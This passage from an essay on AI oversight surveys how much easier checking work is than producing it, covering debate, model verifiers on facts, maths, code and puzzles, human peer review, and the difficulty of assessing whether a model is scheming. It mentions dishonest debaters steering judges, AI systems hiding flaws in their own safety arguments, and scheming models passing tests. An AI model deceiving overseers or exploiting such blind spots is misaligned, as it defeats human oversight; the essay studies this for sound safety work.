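Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a similar result for debate in their 2018 paper. With ideal debaters, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, compared with only those in NP when the judge checks a single piece of evidence. Suppose one debater claims that the first player in a board game can force a win from some position within 100 moves. If each move offers ten options, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰ ways the game could go. But the debaters can play a single game, with the one who made the claim moving first, and the judge only has to check who won. Because ideal debaters play perfectly, the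 first debater will win within 100 moves exactly when the claim is true.

This addresses the difficulty with "for all" properties. The judge does not need to consider every possible reply, because the opponent is trying to find the most damaging one. In a debate about whether a program is secure, the opponent would present its best attack, and the judge would check whether it worked.

The result depends on a precise question and a judge who is reliable on the final step. In the board game, the rules determine who has won, and the judge applies them without error. If two debaters argue about whether a policy is fair, they may reach a smaller question about fairness that is as unclear as the original one. A low average error rate would not be enough either, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the game towards a final position that the judge gets wrong, even if only 1% of them are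 like this.

The debaters must also be able to find the best moves, and real debaters may be unable to. Leike considers the objection that fast statistical tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. An honest debater might then know that an opponent's claim of primality is false but be unable to produce a factor to refute it. Leike replies that in this case the debater could explain the test, and people would accept the result as evidence. He concedes that an AI system may have other reliable intuitions that it can't explain. The overseer would then have to discard the system's work, even if it was correct, and either go without or use a method that needs more resources.

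### Which features of a task decide the matter?

The arguments on both sides depend much more on the claim being checked than on its field. The table applies these arguments to several claims.

| Claim | Is the question precise? | What would settle it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| This program halts | Yes | The number of steps, and a run of that length | The run may take too long |
| This program has a security hole | Yes, given rules about what counts | A working attack | Finding the attack |
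| This program has no security hole | Yes, given the same rules | A formal proof | One missed attack is enough |
| This refrigerator is the best one for me | No | Nothing that the buyer can fully state | The buyer's criteria are unclear |
| This safety argument holds for a future model | Usually not | Observing the future model, at least in part | Waiting to find out may be dangerous |

Checking is easiest relative to producing when the question is precise and the producer can supply evidence that the checker can assess. Being able to run the product and see what happens also helps. The advantage shrinks when a claim covers all possible circumstances or when the producer gains from hiding a flaw. A skilled and motivated critic can restore some of the advantage, but only if the judge can recognise a valid criticism.

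Safety arguments often have all of the unfavourable features. They may rely on an unclear standard of safety and make claims about every situation a model could face, and the AI system that wrote the argument might benefit from an error in it. Narrower claims can avoid some of these problems. For example, it is very hard to check that a model has no hidden goal, but easy to check that a test detected the hidden goal in 18 of 20 small models trained to have one, provided that the reviewer can see the experiment. The reviewer must still judge what that result implies about whether the original model has a hidden goal.

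Overseers can also refuse any argument they do not understand, just as they can refuse a program that does not obviously halt. This protects them against arguments that leave them unsure, but not against a wrong argument that seems clear, because they have no reason to refuse it.

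## How large is the verification advantage in mathematics, code and factual questions?

Researchers have mostly measured the gap on tasks that are cheap to score. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
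4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

His "verifier's law" is that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Training by trial and error needs a score for each attempt. When scoring is fast and accurate, developers can run many attempts and learn something from each.

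Wei offers no measurements for this law. His main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he points out that a benchmark that failed these conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Most solved benchmarks would therefore be verifiable even if AI were improving just as fast on tasks that nobody can score. The measurements below come from the kinds of task where checking is likely to look best.

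Wei's conditions also describe a developer's position, and a developer may have help that an overseer lacks. He notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases make a program quick to check. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests first, and without them an overseer may have to solve the problem again. Checking can take about as long as solving, as in Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers. It can also take much longer than producing an answer. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

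Davidson and colleagues divide generation–verification gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes a long search but checking one does not, as with Sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists when a reader can recognise great prose but cannot write it.

Nobody has reliably measured the aesthetic gap because there is no agreed score for aesthetic quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap is especially wide, since a writer has to find something good and new while a judge only has to recognise it. However, a judge who has read little can't tell whether a story is new. The paper also acknowledges that judgments of quality are approximate, so choosing the best-rated work raises average quality but doesn't guarantee that any one piece is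 good.

### Facts

To control what models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as "the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari". They wrote 25 facts in each of six subject areas, stated each fact in ten ways, and trained eight open models on the results. They then asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct, using both the right cure and a wrong one. The training data included none of these questions.

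The models consistently learned to check the invented facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, they checked facts with accuracy well above chance but produced almost none correctly, so guessing does not explain the difference. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never closed for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

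In another experiment, the team changed the answers and trained the models on the revised sentences. The models then gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, probably because the revised sentences did not indicate that the old one was wrong. A test that used only random wrong answers would not reveal this.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The gap was largest for moderately well-known facts, which the models could check but not produce. They could do neither for the most obscure facts and both for the best-known. Longer reasoning made little difference to either ability.

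They illustrate the practical value with two people who disagree about a basketball score from 2013, one of whom is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it is right half the time. If they ask it to judge both claims, it accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. When the verdicts do favour one person, that person is therefore right about 97% of the time. (This assumes that the model's errors on the two claims are independent.)

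Song and colleagues found almost no generation–verification gap on factual questions. They had four Qwen-2 models answer 3,610 trivia questions and filter their own answers, and none gained as much as one percentage point. The largest model answered 41% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. They reason that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking adds little.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the setups differed. In the basketball example, somebody else supplies the right answer and the model only has to recognise it. Song's models judged their own answers, so their mistakes were already plausible to them. Those models also dated from 2024 and lacked the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. A model may therefore help settle a factual dispute between other people even if it can barely correct its own answers.

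### Mathematics: final answers and full proofs

Most mathematics benchmarks count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the answer key. This check takes no mathematical skill, but it can pass a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. It also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests checking without this shortcut. It uses 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads, most of them open-ended, and 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models at the time. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in the solutions. This took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most 15 minutes to write one. People therefore took about ten times as long to check a solution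 as the model took to write it, although most people would find it even harder to write an olympiad proof themselves.

Pandit and colleagues also had 29 models judge the steps. Each model's score is the average of the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. GPT-5 scored 87%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71% and GPT-4.1 scored 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The weaker checkers scored low because they approved nearly every step. One specialised checker scored 78 on an earlier benchmark with mostly easier problems and 37 on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify.

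GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also judged their own solutions. On nearly every problem, they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that checking tends to be easier than solving.

This comparison is an easy test for the checker. Suppose 58 of 100 steps are right. A checker that approves all 100 without checking any is correct about 58, so it scores the same as the solver. To beat the solver, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The graders also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a checker that notices one mistake can get credit for several steps.

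How useful a checker is also depends on how often the solver is right. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. If a checker correctly judged 90% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, which is roughly GPT-5's average on whole solutions, about two-thirds of the Claude solutions it accepted would still be wrong.

Pandit and colleagues improved some checkers by letting them reason for longer. One open model, gpt-oss-120B, rose from 61 to 75 on a score that penalises approving everything. But taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts from a smaller model in the same family hardly helped. Checking a proof may therefore take a lot of work even if it is easier than writing one.

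### Code

Good tests make many programs quick to check, but this doesn't show that reading code is easier than writing it. Wei thinks that following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. Code can also pass its tests and still be incorrect, and a project's maintainers may reject code that passes.

Models may even be worse at judging tests than at writing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses a study of test oracles, the parts of a test that state what a program should do. Language models were better at writing oracles than at telling which existing ones were right. Because the study covered tests rather than programs, it doesn't show that models are better at writing programs than at checking them. But if a developer asks a model to write tests and then confirm that they are right, the confirmation may be less reliable than the tests.

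### Who checks whose work?

The same task can have a large gap for one pair of models and almost none for another. Zhou and colleagues studied this with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in logical and scientific reasoning.

Checkers rejected more right answers on harder problems, and transcripts suggest this was because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. A checker whose own solution was wrong could reject a right answer, and 39% of wrongful rejections on hard problems contained such a mistake. These models were partly solving the problem again when they checked an answer, which helps to explain why better solvers were usually better checkers.

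On medium-difficulty mathematics problems, checking accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard ones, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard reasoning problems checkers did worse than chance.

Wrong answers from the stronger solver were much harder to catch. The checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was right by about 3.1 for the weaker solver and only 1.2 for the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models built consistent arguments on an early error.

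Filtering therefore helped weaker solvers most. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma-2 9B trailed Gemma-2 27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. For strong solvers, filtering added at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

The gain from checking also depends on whether a model checks its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain as the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted minus the solver's accuracy. It was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on others, but self-checking added little on any task.

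The newer reasoning models gained least from checking themselves, although Song and colleagues found in 2024 that the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train a model. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If they are right, a small measured gap does not mean that a task is hard to check, because the first answer already includes the benefit of checking.

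A second model can help identify wrong answers without giving a verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the answer's words were under a second model. They scored this signal by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer was more improbable than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 would be chance.

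On multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the first model's uncertainty was already a good guide, scoring 0.78 to 0.86 in the highlighted pairs of models. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the second model's surprise scored only 0.65 to 0.70 in the highlighted pairs.

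These scores do not measure a generation–verification gap, because nobody compared the effort or accuracy of checking with that of solving. In many pairs, the second model was also better at answering the questions, so it may have recognised errors because it knew the answers. However, Gorbett and Jana found that, on MMLU, the size of the difference in ability between the two models did not predict how well the signal worked. A checker with different weaknesses may therefore be useful even if it is no more capable than the model it checks.

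### Puzzles that models solved better than they checked

Some tasks have a cheap and perfect check that a model fails to use. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle:

- In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched.
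- In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again until it approved one or ran out of attempts. In a second version, a simple program checked each solution and reported to GPT-4 only whether it was correct. The table's three accuracy columns come from 100 puzzles of each kind. The last column comes from a separate test in which GPT-4 judged larger sets of proposed solutions.

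| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks | Right solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, although the drop in the Game of 24 was only two puzzles. In the separate test, GPT-4 accepted 4% of correct graph colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its verdicts were correct 72% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been correct 76% of the time.

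Most of the benefit came from the program's accurate checking and from enough guesses, and its feedback mattered less. Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without feedback, and keeping any solution the program approved, gave scores of 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% on the four puzzles.

Later work was more successful. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on small Blocksworld puzzles from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. They gave the model the rules for each action and had it check its plan one move at a time, keeping track of where the blocks were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 68% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld, and on a harder delivery-planning task Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

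Both the models and the instructions differed from those in the GPT-4 experiment, so it is unclear which explains the different results. All of these models are now old, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions also makes them judge those solutions much more accurately. GPT-4's failure on a few puzzles is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit.

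However, reasoning models still sometimes fail at verification. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested models on Japanese riddles and classified some of four reasoning models' wrong answers as verification failures. The share ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to 39% for Grok 4.

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, offer a more general reason to expect negative gaps. They hypothesise that a model's ability to generate may not depend on a matching ability to understand, whereas people who can write an expert answer can usually understand one. Their experiments with text and images broadly supported this, although the results varied by task. These experiments predate reasoning models, and understanding an answer differs somewhat from checking it. But if the hypothesis is right, an overseer should not assume that a model can judge a kind of work well just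 because it can produce it well.

### How the cost of checking can fall

A gap can also change when someone invents a better check. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a checker that almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions have the intended meaning.

The obstacle has been the labour of translating ordinary proofs into Lean. If an AI system does the translation, nobody has to trust the system, because Lean will reject a proof with a faulty step. The overseer then has to read only what the proof claims to prove, rather than the whole proof.

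Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work formalising a proof could save its readers. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a referee found a gap that took about a year to repair. If the reported formalisation of the theorem is complete, readers no longer need to search the argument for such gaps.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Checking all 722 by hand would take about 1,800 hours at the olympiad graders' rate of two and a half hours per solution, and research papers usually take far longer to check. A manuscript without a Lean proof could therefore leave the overseer much more work than one with a Lean proof, even though the same model wrote both.

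This approach works only for claims that someone can state formally, so it does not help with questions such as whether a policy is fair.

The measurements in the following table use different scales, so a larger number does not mean a larger gap.

| Domain | Kind of check | Measured gap | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied by someone else | Model judges a proposed answer | For 2013 basketball scores, GPT 5.4 produced 50%, accepted 80% of right answers and rejected 88% of wrong ones | Models may accept outdated answers as well as current ones |
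| A model's own factual answers | Model filters what it produced | Under 1 point | 2024 models without assistant training |
| Mathematics with a final answer | Another model filters the answers | About 10 points at most for strong solvers | Larger for weaker solvers, whose errors are easier to spot |
| Olympiad proofs | Model judges each step | Models judged more of their own steps correctly than they wrote correctly | Approving every step would already equal the solver's score |
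| Formal proofs | Lean checks each step | No model comparison, but false acceptance is close to zero | The formal statement may not mean what the reader thinks |
| Code | Tests, or a model judging tests | Models wrote test oracles better than they judged them | The result concerns tests, not whole programs |
| Planning and puzzles | Model criticises its own solution | From −14 to +15 points for GPT-4; about +40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld | Depends heavily on the model and its instructions |
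| Creative work | Reader or model states a preference | No reliable number | No agreed score |

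## How well can people check research, strategy and ethics?

Results on mathematics, code and trivia don't show whether research, strategy and ethics are easy to check. The argument against trusting oversight experiments holds only if checking them is laborious or unreliable. The best evidence on this comes from studies of people judging such work.

### Three kinds of research or a single scale

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise metric improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can run more experiments and are fairly good at checking mathematics. In conceptual research, they can't rely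 on experiments or mathematics, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

He believes people have a strong record of evaluating normal science, where experts have come to agree on much. Their record on conceptual research is much weaker, because disagreements there are common and hard to resolve.

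These categories depend on which checks are available, not on how much original thinking the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions. A forecast for 2040 has a definite right answer, but it is conceptual research for anyone who has to act on it before it can be checked.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that the three categories are a distraction and that a single scale from easy to hard to verify would be enough. In his view, some people in every field can often recognise a good idea from hints and indirect evidence. In biology, they can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in. Philosophers usually can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can rise to senior posts and hire others who agree.

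Carlsmith accepts that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wants to explain what makes a task easy or hard to verify. He considers experiments and formal methods among the most important factors.

A single scale does make it easier to see that one field can contain some claims that are easy to check and others that are hard. Another critic gave the example of two conflicting estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The critic suspects that the shorter estimate instead measures how fast the chemicals drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers without revealing the mistake.

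Carlsmith replied that an experiment could probably test this explanation once someone had proposed it. But the critic was worried about mistakes that nobody points out. If an AI system reports a gap in a paper, a reader can usually confirm it, but can't confirm that the paper has no other gaps. The same is true of security holes in software.

### Two committees and the same papers

Nobody has an answer key for research quality, so many studies measure whether reviewers agree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, chose about a tenth of submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

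| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees' agreement scored 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect agreement. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had run the process again. *The Review Lottery* (2026) studied reviewing at another conference, ICLR, and its simulation closely matched the rate of split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021, so the problem is probably not limited to NeurIPS.

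Disagreement between reviewers shows that checking is unreliable only if the question has a right answer, such as whether a proof is valid. Reviewers who disagree about whether a topic is exciting may both be reporting their tastes accurately.

The split decisions of 2021 included both kinds of disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers to compare the two sets of reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, which does show unreliable checking.

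After correcting for reviewers who were generous or harsh overall, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores reflected a view of the paper that other reviewers did not share. Some of this was probably error, but some came from differences in expertise or in what reviewers valued.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with later citations. They found no significant relationship among 414 accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

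Citations are a crude measure of quality, and a relationship between review scores and citations is harder to detect among accepted papers because most of them scored well. But the 2021 results also suggest that reviewers struggle to identify the best papers. When the two committees chose papers to highlight at the conference, one picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. An overseer who has to reject bad work may therefore do better than one who has to find the best research direction.

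*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) offers a broader measure, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a different reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Suppose that one paper in each pair really is better, and that every reviewer has the same chance, a, of recognising it. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

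a² + (1 − a)² = 0.61

This gives a ≈ 0.73. If reviewers share biases, their accuracy could be lower even with the same rate of agreement. And if "better" is partly a matter of taste, no single number describes their accuracy.

### Planted errors and repeated experiments

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by adding errors to a paper. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which the *BMJ*, a medical journal, sent reviewers three papers that each contained nine deliberate major errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors.

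If a paper has one major error and three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of catching it, all three would miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). They would all miss it more often if reviewers tend to miss the same errors. However, finding three errors may be enough to reject a paper that contains nine, so the reviewers may have judged these papers better than their error counts suggest.

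Another way to check a published result is to repeat the study. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the originals, 97% reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect in the replications was half as large as in the originals. If every original effect had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 positive results should have replicated, but only 35 did.

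A failed replication does not prove that the original study was wrong, since the two studies may differ in some way that matters. The results also estimate only the accuracy of accepted work, because all of the original studies had passed review. Measuring the reviewers' false acceptance rate would require repeating studies they had rejected as well.

Larger, more recent projects have had somewhat better results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) held up. Cancer biology has a similar problem. According to The New York Times (2026), researchers repeated 50 experiments in that field, and fewer than half of the results held up.

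Even whether a study replicated can be fuzzy. The same 2026 project compared 13 definitions of success, and its estimates of the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An experimenter who used replication as an answer key would have to choose one definition.

These results weaken the claim that people evaluate normal science well, because reviewers often let unreliable findings through. Later experiments revealed many of those findings, which supports part of the claim. The correction was slow, however, as replication results for the psychology studies from 2008 did not appear until 2015.

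People may also know more than journals' decisions reflect. SCORE, the research programme behind the 2026 replications, tested whether experts could predict which findings would replicate. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes their forecasts as reasonably accurate. Asking reviewers to predict whether a finding will replicate might therefore be a better check than asking them whether to publish it.

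### Strategy and the need for feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

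Chess meets both conditions, because the rules never change and a bad move often leads to a loss within the hour. Strategy usually meets neither. A government that adopts one policy towards a rival cannot observe what a different policy would have done, and the results may take years to appear and depend on many other events.

Philip Tetlock tested political judgement by collecting forecasts that he could score later. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 28,000 predictions by 284 experts. On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who treated every outcome as equally likely, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

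Unlike the NeurIPS experiments, this measures accuracy, because the forecasts could eventually be compared with what happened. But it measures how well experts make forecasts, and people might be better or worse at checking someone else's. It also leaves out much of what makes strategy hard to judge. People can check a forecast of war by waiting to see whether one starts, but they can't observe whether a different policy would have prevented it.

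Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging, because some participants consistently predicted events better than others and kept doing so after the organisers identified them. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, which gave forecasters the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. The tournaments therefore support using scores to choose judges for short-term questions, but they provide much less evidence about plans whose results take decades.

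### Ethics without an answer key

Moral judgement is harder to score because people disagree about whether moral questions have right answers. Researchers can still test whether irrelevant details affect a person's verdicts.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards someone else in the first dilemma, or by pushing someone into its path in the other. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

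In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order still affected the answers of ethics specialists, and that encouraging participants to reflect before answering did not remove the effect.

An order effect is evidence of unreliability even when nobody knows the right answer. If seeing the dilemmas in a different order would change a philosopher's verdict on the same case, the two verdicts can't both be right. Someone who denies that there are moral facts could still object to a judge whose decisions depend on the order of the cases. However, the participants considered brief, artificial dilemmas, and the average effect does not imply that most of their moral judgements are unstable.

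Surveys of disagreement are harder to interpret. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 31% towards consequentialism (the view that only results matter). If exactly one of these theories is true, most respondents did not favour it. But about a quarter favoured the view that there are no moral facts, and if that view is right, none of the three theories may be true in the required sense.

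Disagreement about theories can also make disagreement about cases look larger than it is. In the same survey, about 63% favoured diverting the trolley and 13% opposed it. Carlsmith adds that philosophers often agree about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion. An overseer may therefore be able to check whether an ethical argument is careful, but not whether its conclusion is right.

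In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers could flag papers that might need an ethics review. Of the papers that both committees reviewed, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they flagged only three of the same papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have shared fewer than one on average, so the flags carried some information. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about which papers to flag. Clearer instructions might therefore make flagging more consistent, even if reviewers still disagreed about ethics.

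None of these studies compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, so they do not measure a generation–verification gap. Reviewing a paper is much quicker than writing one, but the evidence is that reviews often miss errors.

### Why alignment research may be harder still

Bowkis and colleagues argue that checking alignment research poses difficulties that ordinary peer review does not. They consider a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of this research and each generation helps to assess the next. The plan's final product is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

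Researchers cannot safely release such a system to find out, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies. Researchers trying to make a model more capable have an easier task, because they can usually run it on a benchmark and see whether it improved.

Most fields can recover from bad judgement through trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake did little harm, but if developers wrongly believe that a powerful AI system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the error.

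Alignment research therefore lacks the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, at least for judgements about future systems. The environment may also be irregular, because what researchers learn from one generation of models may not apply well to the next.

Bowkis and colleagues expect research errors by AI systems to be harder to spot than errors by people. For example, an AI agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. AI systems could also produce far more research than people have time to review carefully.

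### Ten studies with the same weakness

A safety assessment may also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

An invented example shows how much this can matter.

1. Before seeing any studies, reviewers think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming.
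2. Each study tests the model once. A model that isn't scheming always passes.
3. There is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong. In that case, a scheming model passes every test.
4. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test 25% of the time, independently of the others.

A scheming model would pass any one study 40% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. But the ten studies are not independent, so it would be a mistake to calculate its chance of passing all ten as 0.4¹⁰.

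In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 800 are not scheming and 200 are. All 800 pass the ten tests. Reviewers who treat the tests as independent would expect about 0.02 scheming models to pass, or roughly one in every 38,000 passing models. But the theory is wrong for 40 of the scheming models, and all 40 pass, while almost none of the other 160 do. The true chance that a passing model is scheming is therefore 40/840, or about 1 in 21.

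| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if reviewers assume independence | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 4.8% |

After the third test, more tests of the same kind hardly help. The next seven lower the chance that the model is scheming by only about 0.3 percentage points in total. A single test that did not depend on the theory, and that 40% of scheming models also passed, would lower it from 4.8% to 2.0%.

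Reviewers could check all ten studies carefully and find nothing wrong, but the estimated risk of scheming would still depend almost entirely on how likely the shared theory is to be wrong. None of the studies tests that, and estimating it is itself a fuzzy judgement. If the chance were 2% instead of 20%, the risk of scheming after ten passes would be about 0.5%, and if it were 50%, the risk would be 11%.

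Reviewers may not know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues say that studies may share errors because the AI systems that did the research had the same training, the people who review it have the same biases, or the studies use the same methods. An AI system could reduce the number of dependencies by picking out a few key papers, but reviewers would then have to trust its choice.

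### How much of alignment research is ordinary science?

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science. His examples include experiments that made a model pretend to share its developers' aims, and studies showing that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in other ways. Other researchers can question the interpretation and run further experiments. Carlsmith considers this kind of research unusually easy to test, because researchers can run experiments at computer speed and can examine a model's internal workings much more closely than a neuroscientist can examine a living brain.

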